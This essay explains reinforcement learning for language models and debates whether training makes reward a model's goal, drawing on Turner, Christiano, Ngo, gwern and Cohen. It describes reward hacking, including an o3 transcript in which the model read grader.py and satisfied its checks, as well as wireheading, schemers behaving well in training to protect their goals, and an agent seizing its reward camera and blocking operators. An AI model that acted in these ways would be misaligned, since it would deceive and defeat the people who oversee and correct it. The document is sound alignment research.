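# How reinforced thoughts about reward could make reward a model's goal

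## What does reinforcement learning do to a model, and what would it mean for the model to want reward?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a first stage called pretraining, in which the model gains a broad command of language and facts by learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning then makes the model better at tasks that someone can score, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that runs.

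Researchers call the number the reward, a word that brings to mind a dog working for biscuits. If a model trained this way were like the dog, it would want its reward and choose whatever behaviour it expected to earn more. That would matter for safety, because the model would serve its users only to the extent that doing so raised its score. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the training algorithm does with the number and what "wanting" could mean for a language model.

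### How the update works

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and a sampling program draws one of them. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. One round of reinforcement learning then goes like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task and has it make several attempts. Because the sampling is random, the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer, is a rollout.
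2. A grader scores each rollout. The grader can be a human rater, another language model, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the right ones. The grader's number is the reward.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward of the group from each rollout's reward. Researchers call the remainder the advantage. It is positive for better-than-average rollouts and negative for worse ones.
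4. The training program changes the weights a little, so that every token in the above-average rollouts becomes more probable in its context and every token in the others becomes less probable.

The altered model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, this way. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts sampled for each. Over 10,400 steps, this produced about 5.3 million scored rollouts. For competition programming problems, the grader ran the model's code against a fixed list of test cases. The model also received reward for putting its reasoning inside designated tags.

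The rule in step 4 is a form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a group of $G$ rollouts on a task $q$, the change in the weights $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar R$ is the group average, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th token of that rollout, given the task and the tokens before it. Applying $\nabla_\theta \log$ to this probability gives the direction to nudge the weights to make that token more probable. So each token has its own direction, but the reward contributes the same multiplier to every token in the rollout.

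Suppose four rollouts on a coding task score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. To simplify, suppose the model makes only one choice, whether to sort a list, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of sorting through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The weight starts at 0, so $p$ starts at 50%. Both successful rollouts sorted the list and both failures did not. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = +0.5$ for sorting and $-p = -0.5$ for not sorting. Multiplying each gradient by its advantage gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for each success and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$ for each failure, so all four rollouts increase $\theta$, and their average is 0.25. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of sorting rises from 50% to about 56%. Real training takes far smaller steps and many more of them.

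The failures did half the work there, which is one benefit of subtracting the average. The other is less noise. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the model's action leaves the expected direction of the update alone and reduces its variance. (The group average does depend slightly on the rollout it is subtracted from, but they show that this only rescales the update.)

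The example also shows how crudely credit is assigned. If both successful rollouts had happened to contain a cheerful code comment and the failures had not, the comment would have become more probable along with the sorting. Such coincidences average out over many groups, since a useless comment appears in failures about as often as in successes. Anything that appears more consistently in successes than in failures keeps becoming more probable.

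When all four rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, whatever approach it took. This is common. Bay and Yearick used measured solve rates for 215,608 maths problems to calculate that, in 44% of groups of eight, every rollout would get the same score.

Training recipes refine the basic rule, but none of the refinements described here shows the model its score. The popular algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. DeepSeek's version also limits how much credit a token can get once its probability has moved too far, and pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself.

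### Where the score goes

The model has little contact with its reward during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the input at each step is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. This input does not include the reward. The grader scores the text after it is complete, and the update rule uses the score as a multiplier. The next rollout starts from a fresh prompt, so earlier scores affect it only through the changed weights.

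A model's input during training normally contains no score, but there are exceptions. A developer can write past scores into the prompt, and a few methods train a model with the desired score as an input. Other methods train a second network to predict reward and use its predictions to help compute the update, but the main model's input still contains no score.

So a model can improve for millions of rollouts without having any notion of reward. But a language model may well have picked up the notion elsewhere. Its pretraining text includes explanations of reinforcement learning, task descriptions mention tests, and sometimes the grading program is in the model's working folder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, reproduces a transcript from the training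 of OpenAI's model o3. A version of the model found a file named grader.py and added an unrelated piece of string-handling to its code because the file checked for it. The researchers chose the transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it shows that a model can learn about its grader by reading.

### Four things that look alike

People say "the model is after reward" to mean at least four things: it gets high reward, it gets high reward in a way nobody intended, it has some idea of what the grader checks, or it acts as it does because of the score it expects. One small coding task is enough to show how these differ.

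The user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs five unit tests and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. All five tests use lists of odd length, where the median is the middle value after sorting. The median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle values, but no test checks that case. This is a grader blind spot, a place where the grader's score departs from what the designers want. The five rollouts below all earn a reward of 1.

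| What happens in the rollout | Reward hacking? | Represents the grader? | Acts because of the expected score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a full median function and never considers tests | no | no | no |
| Out of habit, the model returns the middle value, which is wrong for even lengths | yes | no | no |
| The model guesses that the tests use only odd lengths, and handles even lengths anyway because the user asked for a median | no | yes | no |
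| The model writes a full median function because it expects the tests to cover both cases | no | yes | yes |
| The model guesses that the tests use only odd lengths, and leaves out the even case because it will not affect the score | yes | yes | yes |

If these five were in one group with some failures, they would all get the same advantage, and the update would make everything in them more likely, including the thoughts about tests in the last three.

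Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. Some writers reserve the term for deliberate exploits and would call the second rollout a bug that the tests missed. The wider definition is useful because we can identify reward hacking from the code and tests alone and treat motive as a separate question. Much reward hacking involves no motive concerning reward. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Nobody supposes that the program had a concept of being scored. Reward hacking is common enough to affect how developers choose graders. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale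 training. The company did use one for general requests, but it applied the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

A model represents the grader when it carries information about what the grader checks. This information can appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity, and the model may or may not use it. The third rollout contains a correct guess about the tests, but the guess has no effect on the code.

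The remaining possibility is that the model acts because of the score it expects, which is what this report means by wanting reward. A reward-seeker is a model that represents its grader or reward and chooses actions because it believes they will score well. This definition concerns what the model's choices depend on and assumes nothing about feelings. It also suggests a test, which is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. The code in the fourth rollout is faultless, but if the model had believed that the tests expect the lower of the two middle values, a reward-seeker would have written a function that returns the lower value, even though the user still wants a median. Højmark and colleagues base their measurements on this idea, and define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about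 what the grader rewards.

I think wanting reward is a matter of degree, and it can also vary by setting. The same model might attend closely to graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in casual conversation. This usage is broader than some, since it also covers a model that tries to please an evaluator after training or a monitor in deployment.

### Reward as an end and reward as a means

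A terminal reward-seeker pursues reward for its own sake, while an instrumental reward-seeker pursues it to protect or advance some other goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power, compares the first to an employee who values good performance reviews in themselves. The second is like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. A third employee, who just wants to make good widgets, may get equally good reviews without aiming at them.

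It also matters which score the model cares about. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose reward is used in training to update the actions taken in it. In a typical task, that is one rollout, though the boundary is harder to draw in other cases. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends, such as getting as much reward as possible for ever. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain or keep influence for a beyond-episode goal. Every schemer is therefore a kind of instrumental reward-seeker, but some instrumental reward-seekers are not schemers, such as Carlsmith's example of a model that scores well because it wants its designers to get raises.

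Nothing in the update rule settles which of these characters, if any, training will produce.

### Why good behaviour in training does not settle it

In the earlier median function example, a model that writes what the user asked for and a model that writes what it expects the tests to reward produce the same code if the tests cover every case correctly.

Suppose the person who wrote the tests made a mistake, so that one test requires the lower middle value for an even-length list. The first model writes a correct median function and gets 0. The reward-seeker, if it has worked out what the test requires, writes the wrong function and gets 1. Training on this task then makes the wrong function more likely.

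Sometimes there are no tests at all, as when an ordinary user asks for the function and nobody scores the result. The first model still has a goal. According to Højmark and colleagues, the approval that the reward-seeker was tracking is now undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. An instrumental reward-seeker has a further reason to behave differently, because it needs to satisfy graders only while they can affect something it cares about.

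Developers usually respond to a model that has learned the wrong goal by training it more, and this works for many wrong goals. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins that learns to collect anything gold. If it is then trained among gold cupcakes but still rewarded only for coins, it scores badly, and the updates can correct its goal. A reward-seeker in the same environment collects the coins because only coins are rewarded. It also does well on each new task the developers add, provided they grade the task correctly and the model can tell what the grader rewards. If all its rollouts on a task pass, their advantages are all zero, so training on that task doesn't change its motives.

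## Why might a model trained on reward not want reward?

Training on tasks that a model always passes can neither create nor remove an interest in reward. A model that simply does its tasks well already gets full reward, so the updates don't make it care about reward. Anyone who expects training to produce reward-seekers has to explain where their interest in reward would come from.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Turner argued that people usually skip this explanation. Turner works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and admits that he nevertheless held the view he criticizes in the essay. The essay drew long replies, several from researchers who accepted much of it but thought he had stated it far too strongly.

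His main claim is that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake, though he allows that they may care about it a little, as many people do. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a reward optimizer, unlike a reward-seeker as defined above, need not represent reward at all.

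In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is the network itself. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from scored attempts, without building a separate model of the world to plan with. REINFORCE and GRPO are both such methods, so the essay covers the usual training of language models.

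### Why press the button?

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which hints at pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as "if that looks like trash, grab it". Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the press would strengthen its decision to press, and it would press more often.

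Turner asks why a robot trained to put away trash would want to press its reward button. The robot's decisions come from computations that past updates strengthened, and those computations were about trash. Pressing the button doesn't put any trash away. The name "reward" makes the button sound attractive to anyone, but if we call it a "cognition-updater", it is a device for altering the robot's own mind, which the robot has no use for.

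One could reply that the robot might have been thinking about reward, with thoughts like "putting this away will get me reward, so grab it". Turner answers that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "putting this away will lead to a blue wall", and nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. He makes an exception for an agent that already acts on thoughts about reward, and he later revised the answer with language models in mind. The comparison seems weak for language models because they have read a great deal about tests and grading, but nothing that suggests wall colour decides whether an attempt succeeds.

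Turner also claims that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a goal. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while reward determines how the algorithm changes the network. Under the group-average rule, a correct program that scores 1 has no effect on the network if the other fifteen programs are also correct, but is strongly reinforced if they all fail, even though the outcome is equally good in both cases. Designers also give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving towards the can, without valuing those steps in themselves.

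Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that fewer people were making this mistake than Turner supposed, though he said he had once made it himself. He proposed separating the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The algorithm aims at reward in the sense that its designers built it to raise the average score. A textbook that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises reinforcement is correct about the algorithm, and most researchers would agree, if asked, that the trained policy may have a different goal. Turner answered that he kept meeting researchers who agreed when asked but forgot the point when predicting what a trained system would do. It is hard to settle how common the mistake was, but the claim that a policy may have a goal other than reward doesn't depend on the answer.

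Ngo also objected to the essay's advice to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. If a developer rewards lies, the model will probably become less honest, whether or not it cares about reward, so improving the reward is still one of the few tools developers have. Turner agreed about the obvious cases but doubted that anyone knows how subtler changes to the reward affect what a model comes to value.

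### Rewards that training never finds

Some theorems seem to show that a model trained on reward will want reward. They give conditions under which a learning algorithm must arrive at the policy that collects the most reward. If pressing a button gives more reward than anything else, that policy will press the button.

Turner's example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an entry $V(s)$ for every state $s$ the agent could be in. The entry estimates how much reward the agent can collect from there on. The algorithm sweeps through the table again and again, updating each entry by the rule

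$$V(s)\leftarrow \max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 1 per step for tidying at home. Tidying forever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. Ten steps away is a button that gives a reward of 100 once and nothing afterwards. On the first sweep, the entry for the button's location rises to 100. On the second sweep, the entry next to it rises to 90. After eleven sweeps, the value has spread back to the robot's home, where it is $100\times 0.9^{10}$, or about 35. This is more than 10, so the robot goes to the button. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which such an algorithm would force a person to go and take.

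Value iteration can do this because it uses the reward for every action in every state, including those the agent has never tried. A policy gradient adds up terms only for rollouts the model has produced. If no rollout includes the button, the 100 never appears in an advantage or changes a weight. Convergence theorems for algorithms that learn from experience typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself, and he concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit".

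Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, thought that Turner relied too heavily on incomplete exploration. For an agent to learn to care about the task and not about reward, the two would have to agree perfectly in everything the agent tries, which he called an extremely strong condition. The program that circled endlessly in the boat-racing game found the gap between points and winning in ordinary play, without having to reach a remote button. So incomplete exploration gives a reason to doubt that a model will learn to seize the machinery that computes its reward if it has never come near that machinery. It gives much less reason to doubt that a model will learn to exploit a grader's blind spots in everyday tasks.

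### Selecting for reward, and for everything that comes with it

A simpler argument for expecting reward-seekers is that training keeps whatever gets high reward, and a policy that pursues reward should get a lot of it.

Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that pursues any of the three will score the same, so the scores are no reason to expect one over the others.

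He adds that the same argument would imply that humans pursue inclusive genetic fitness, since evolution selected them for it. This fitness is roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Most people don't organise their lives around it, and many use contraception. So creatures don't necessarily pursue what they were selected for.

Christiano accepted that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights, is not guaranteed to select a policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded. But he usually expects it to do so over time, because if a system understands the world well, such a policy will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task. He also questioned whether a policy must already contain thoughts about reward before training can strengthen them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, had no grasp of what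 words mean early in its pretraining, but it developed one, or something like one, because that improved its predictions.

Turner gave two replies. The first is that pretraining provides the right next word at every position, while reinforcement learning only makes the actions the policy took more or less likely. The second is that an update should build mainly on what the network was tracking when it acted. To learn a maze, an agent has to tell exits from walls, since it should turn right only when there is an exit on the right. It has no comparable need to represent where a computer stores the score.

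The maze reply holds as long as the task determines what earns reward, but it fails when the same request can be graded in different ways. Suppose some test suites require the median of an even-length list to be the average of the two middle values, while others require the lower one. The request for a median then no longer determines the score, and a policy that represents the tests can do better than one that doesn't. So Turner's argument is a reason to expect task-directed policies where graders are accurate, and Christiano's is a reason to expect reward-directed policies where they are not.

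Christiano thought the comparison with evolution was weak evidence, partly because people do seem to want thriving grandchildren fairly strongly. Michael Cohen, who studies the expected behaviour of advanced agents, discusses the comparison in Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He thinks evolution has failed to produce fitness-maximisers because it is slow and crude, and he expects future algorithms to discard policies that earn less reward much faster. He also argues that training could correct policies for situations that have not yet arisen, which evolution cannot do. For example, sperm banks are too recent for natural selection to have shaped how people respond to them, but a training algorithm with access to a model of the world could generate imaginary cases involving sperm banks, identify which policies do badly, and correct them before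 any such case arises.

Only algorithms with such a world model have that advantage, and the plain policy gradient that Turner considers doesn't have one. His argument from evolution also needs only one case in which selection failed to produce something that pursues what was selected for, and humans are such a case. But that one case is little evidence of how often reinforcement learning will fail in the same way.

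### Would an agent protect the goals it has?

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal and triggers it directly. Turner thinks most capable agents would have a reason to refuse. By the time the robot understands its reward button, it already cares about putting trash away. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about pressing instead, and the trash would stay on the floor. So it doesn't press the button, much as a person who loves their family might avoid heroin.

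This depends on the robot being able to foresee the button's effect before it first presses it. If it hit the button by accident early on, the update would make it press again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot has that foresight.

In his exchange with Christiano, he gave a more general version. Training has made an agent fond of raspberries, each of which gives a reward of 1. The agent now faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze. The reward of 100 then never enters its training data, so no update shifts its tastes towards blueberries.

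Another commenter found this combination of abilities odd. An agent that can predict a large update from the blueberry has in effect predicted a large reward, and a planning system that chooses by predicted reward would go in and get it. A third participant replied that a system can predict reward correctly and still choose by values it learned earlier. Engineers can build systems of either kind, so the example shows what could happen to some agents.

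Language models have less control over their experience than the raspberry agent. The developer picks the tasks, and the model samples its actions at random, so it can avoid an update only by making the unwanted action extremely rare. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through about 5.3 million rollouts. If every rollout had offered a high-reward action that the model took only once in a million times, it would still have taken that action about five times, and each update would have made the action more likely. A model that wants to keep its goals might also do the opposite and score well on purpose, pursuing reward as a means of getting training to leave those goals alone.

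### Learners that plan

Turner concedes that reward is clearly the goal in one case, AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so reward is explicitly part of its decision rule. Turner expects that it would kill its operators and then wirehead forever. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method whose agents become more like AIXI as they improve.

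The pseudonymous essayist gwern thinks the exceptions cover far more than this. One of his examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It searches through possible continuations and uses a network to estimate who is winning. He argues that with enough search, the program reaches the actual ends of games, and their results override any errors in the estimates. When ahead, programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because only winning counts. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's estimates, which past reinforcement shaped, so the whole system may be aiming at something that was only correlated with reward. Observing how the program plays can hardly settle the disagreement, because in these games reward and winning are the same event. Gwern's example does show that search can correct a rougher proxy for winning,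 such as capturing pieces.

His other example is closer to the kind of training Turner discusses, because it uses plain REINFORCE. A simple network with no input repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. The network learns to pull left. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit, which fits Turner's account well.

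Now suppose a network carries information from one step to the next, sees its past rewards, and is trained while the levers are swapped many times. After training, with its weights frozen, it responds to a swap by failing a few times and then changing levers. It has learned something equivalent to a statistical inference. Suppose the good lever gives reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that a swap has just occurred is 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, because failure is four times as likely after a swap as without one. The odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures and 256:99 after the fourth, when changing levers becomes the better bet. A model-free algorithm has therefore produced a policy that infers which lever is more likely to give reward and chooses it.

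The network can do this because its input includes its rewards, and it needs to because no fixed habit works. Ordinary language model training does not meet the first condition because the input contains no score. But gwern adds that if the input named the rewarded lever, the network would learn to use that too, and would switch levers without having to fail first. A prompt that describes the tests gives a language model similar information.

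After training, the lever network depends entirely on the numbers it reads. If someone fed it false numbers, it would follow them and stop pulling the lever that gives reward.

### When reward is evidence about the goal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns what its goal is from its observations and plans to achieve it. They argue that such an agent can never fully separate a signal from the thing it reports.

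Cohen explains the argument on Hear This Idea with an imaginary magic box. Its screen shows a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the screen, and a program reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of how its actions affect the number. After a while, two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Its reward might be the number on the box, or it might be the number the camera picks up.

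Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the reward becomes 1, the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box is wrong, but the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees could still be right. No observation can be evidence against the idea that the reward signal itself is what matters, because everything the agent observes about its goal comes through that signal. An agent that plans to maximise reward has reason to take control of the camera and to stop people from interfering.

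*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the work, describes a predicted outcome in which an agent outcompetes people for resources such as energy and leaves none for growing food. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen puts the probability of an existential catastrophe above 35%.

The conclusion rests on six assumptions. Two concern power: the agent's actions must be able to affect the reward machinery, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. Designers could make these two assumptions false. Cohen describes sealing the agent in an enclosure with its operator, letting it output only text, and having it pursue only reward received before the operator leaves. The agent must also generate hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, test them when that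 is worthwhile, and be able to run the test without giving up much. A sufficiently capable agent with a card and a camera could meet all of these.

The remaining assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. Pretraining gives language models many biases, and a model that has read millions of ordinary requests may take "fix this bug" to be about the bug. Cohen discusses an assistant with a different strong bias: it is convinced that only hearing its user say it did a perfect job matters. He still counts this assistant as a reward maximiser, and it would have a reason to tamper with the microphone. A model would escape his argument only if its bias favoured some state of the world over any report of it.

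Turner's robot raises a problem that comes before all six. Cohen's idealised agent treats reward as evidence about what its goal is, so a correct belief about the camera changes what it tries to do. The trash robot can have an equally correct belief about its button and still care about trash. In a policy-gradient system, no part of the program turns beliefs about reward into goals, so training would have to create that link. Cohen thinks it would, because policies that do something like hypothesis testing will perform better. His interviewer gave the example of a chatbot that would get better ratings by asking questions to find out what people want from it. Cohen's reasoning here is the same as Christiano's selection argument. For language models, the formal analysis therefore describes what a capable reward-seeker would do, but adds little to the case that training will produce one.

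The same difficulty affects Cohen's argument about agents that learn the wrong goal. Suppose a game always places a star at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learns to go right. When the star moves, Cohen expects a rational agent to try one direction, see whether it gets reward, and adjust. He thinks agents that cannot do this will be less capable. He also notes that in some experiments of this kind the agent no longer sees reward after training, so it has nothing to adjust to.

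Language models don't usually make that comparison even during training, and the training algorithm makes it instead. If a few rollouts hold up the card and score 1 while the rest score 0.4, the update makes holding up the card more likely, whether or not the model has any hypothesis about cameras. Training could therefore produce a habit of tampering in a model that does not want reward.

### What remains of both cases

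Turner is right that training a model on reward does not, by definition, make reward its goal. Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed that it did. Gwern's first lever network, which still pulls left after the swap, is as clear a counterexample as any in the essay.

Turner's stronger claim, that reward will rarely become a primary goal, does not follow from the update rule. It holds best for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its grader, receives accurate scores, and develops other goals before it learns where the scores come from. A language model has already read a lot about tests, raters and reward when it begins reinforcement learning, and its graders make mistakes. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining would change the computations an agent starts with, and that he had not yet tried to analyse how.

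## How could thoughts about reward be reinforced until reward is the goal?

Turner makes an exception for agents that already think about reward, and this matters most for language models. His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. When the pizza tastes good, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, most of which were about the friends, the pizza and the way to the shop. But suppose the person was also thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". The brain strengthens that thought too, so the person will more often do things because they expect reward. Turner accepts that enough of these updates would produce a person who pursues reward for its own sake.

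In 2022 he gave the exception little weight because he thought reward could become an agent's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, before other goals had formed. An agent that has just started reinforcement learning would have no concept of reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. People likewise come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

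Turner has since withdrawn this argument. In a 2025 note on the essay, he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining would let such thoughts occur early. A language model can think about reward from its first rollout, so the updates can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not, on its own, produce a model that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over finishing the task.

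### How a thought becomes more common

Grader-directed reasoning is reasoning about what the grader checks, rewards or misses, rather than about the task, such as "The tests probably include an empty list." A grader that runs unit tests never reads this sentence, but if the code scores above average, the update makes the sentence more likely, along with the rest of the rollout. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, offers a similar conjecture about why models guess an answer and then check that it fits: the reward for a right final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it.

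Whether grader-directed reasoning becomes more common depends on how well the rollouts containing it score. Suppose a rollout contains such reasoning with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training can adjust. The reward gap $g$ is the mean reward of rollouts with grader-directed reasoning minus the mean reward of rollouts without it. Under the plain policy gradient, a rollout with the reasoning changes $z$ by $(1-p)$ times its reward, and a rollout without it changes $z$ by $-p$ times its reward. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the expected change, with $\eta$ again standing for the step size:

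$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\left[p(1-p)\,\bar R_{\text{with}} - (1-p)\,p\,\bar R_{\text{without}}\right] = \eta\,p(1-p)\,g$$

Subtracting the group's average reward only rescales this result slightly. In the earlier example of sorting a list, $p$ is 50% and the gap is 1, so the formula gives the same change of 0.25. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use a version for any number of options, in which the expected push on an option is its probability times its advantage. With two options, the advantage of the first is $(1-p)g$, which gives the same formula.

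The gap is a difference between averages, so the thought doesn't have to cause the higher score. If a model tends to mention the tests in the same rollouts in which it checks its code carefully, the checking can produce the gap, and both behaviors become more common. Later sections discuss when thinking about the grader does raise the score.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes progress very slow while the thought is rare, because few rollouts contain it and training has little to reinforce. Suppose rollouts with grader-directed reasoning pass 52% of the time and the others pass 50%, so the gap is 0.02. If 1% of rollouts contain the reasoning and the learning rate is 1, an average update raises $z$ by only about 0.0002. Treating training as continuous, the time needed to get from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is

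$$T = \frac{1}{\eta g}\left[\,2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}\,\right]_{z_0}^{z_1}$$

A probability of 1% corresponds to $z_0 = -4.595$, where the bracketed expression is about −108.2. At 50%, both $z$ and the expression are 0. The climb from 1% to 50% therefore takes $108.2/0.02$, or about 5,400 time units, where one unit is one average update. Getting from 1% to 10% takes about 4,740 of these units, and getting from 10% to 50% takes about 660. If the starting probability is 0.1%, the climb to 50% takes about 50,600 units, roughly nine times as long. A gap ten times larger would make either climb ten times faster.

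Pretraining therefore affects how quickly thoughts about the grader become common, as well as whether they occur at all. A model that starts out mentioning its grader in one rollout in a hundred could come to mention it in half of them. The same amount of training could leave a model that starts out mentioning it less often almost unchanged. These numbers are not a forecast, because real training uses smaller steps and optimisers that rescale them. The reward gap between rollouts with and without thoughts about the grader also changes as the model gets better at solving tasks either way. The equations in *Physics of RL*, a forum post about a mathematical model of reward-seeking, include this change.

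### Thoughts that make no difference

If the gap is zero, the expected change is zero, but chance can still move the thought's frequency. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the update for a single attempt, which changes the chosen option's logit, $z$, by $(1-p)$ times the advantage when the learning rate is 1. Suppose the thought has a probability of 1%, the learning rate is again 1, and a rollout containing the thought gets an advantage of +0.5. The update raises $z$ by 0.495 and the probability to about 1.6%. If the same rollout had failed and received −0.5, the probability would have fallen to about 0.6%. These chance changes mostly cancel out when the steps are small, but when the steps are large, a few lucky successes early in training could make a useless thought much more common, or a few failures could nearly eliminate it.

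Competition among more than two ways of working adds a complication. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that mixes several fixed ways of responding and adjusts only how often it uses each. They prove that gradient ascent drives the frequency of every way that earns less than the maximum towards zero. Among those tied for the maximum, the ones that were more common at the start increase their lead over the others. Suppose careful thinking about the task and thinking about the grader score equally well, and both beat careless work. Training then removes the careless work and widens the lead of whichever of the other two was more common at the start, which for most tasks is probably thinking about the task.

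Their experiment shows that reinforcing a few words can also strengthen other behaviour a model has learned to associate with them. They first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to begin its answers with either "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", about equally often. As Alice, the model answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As Bob, it did the reverse. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

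The name became common because of the answers that followed it. The model also came to refuse the B questions, although training had never rewarded a refusal. However, Barzdukas and colleagues had built in the link between the name and the behaviour beforehand. A remark about tests that arises naturally may have no such influence on what the model does next.

### When does a thought decide what the model does?

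Mentioning the grader in every rollout does not yet make a model a reward-seeker. Training could lead the model to guess about the tests every time without making its code depend on those guesses.

The frequency formula also applies to this dependence if $p$ is now the probability that the model follows its belief about the tests once it has one. In the earlier example of a median test with a mistake, the gap between complying with the test and ignoring it is 1, so compliance quickly becomes more common. If the tests match the user's request, the gap is zero, so training doesn't push the model to let the tests decide.

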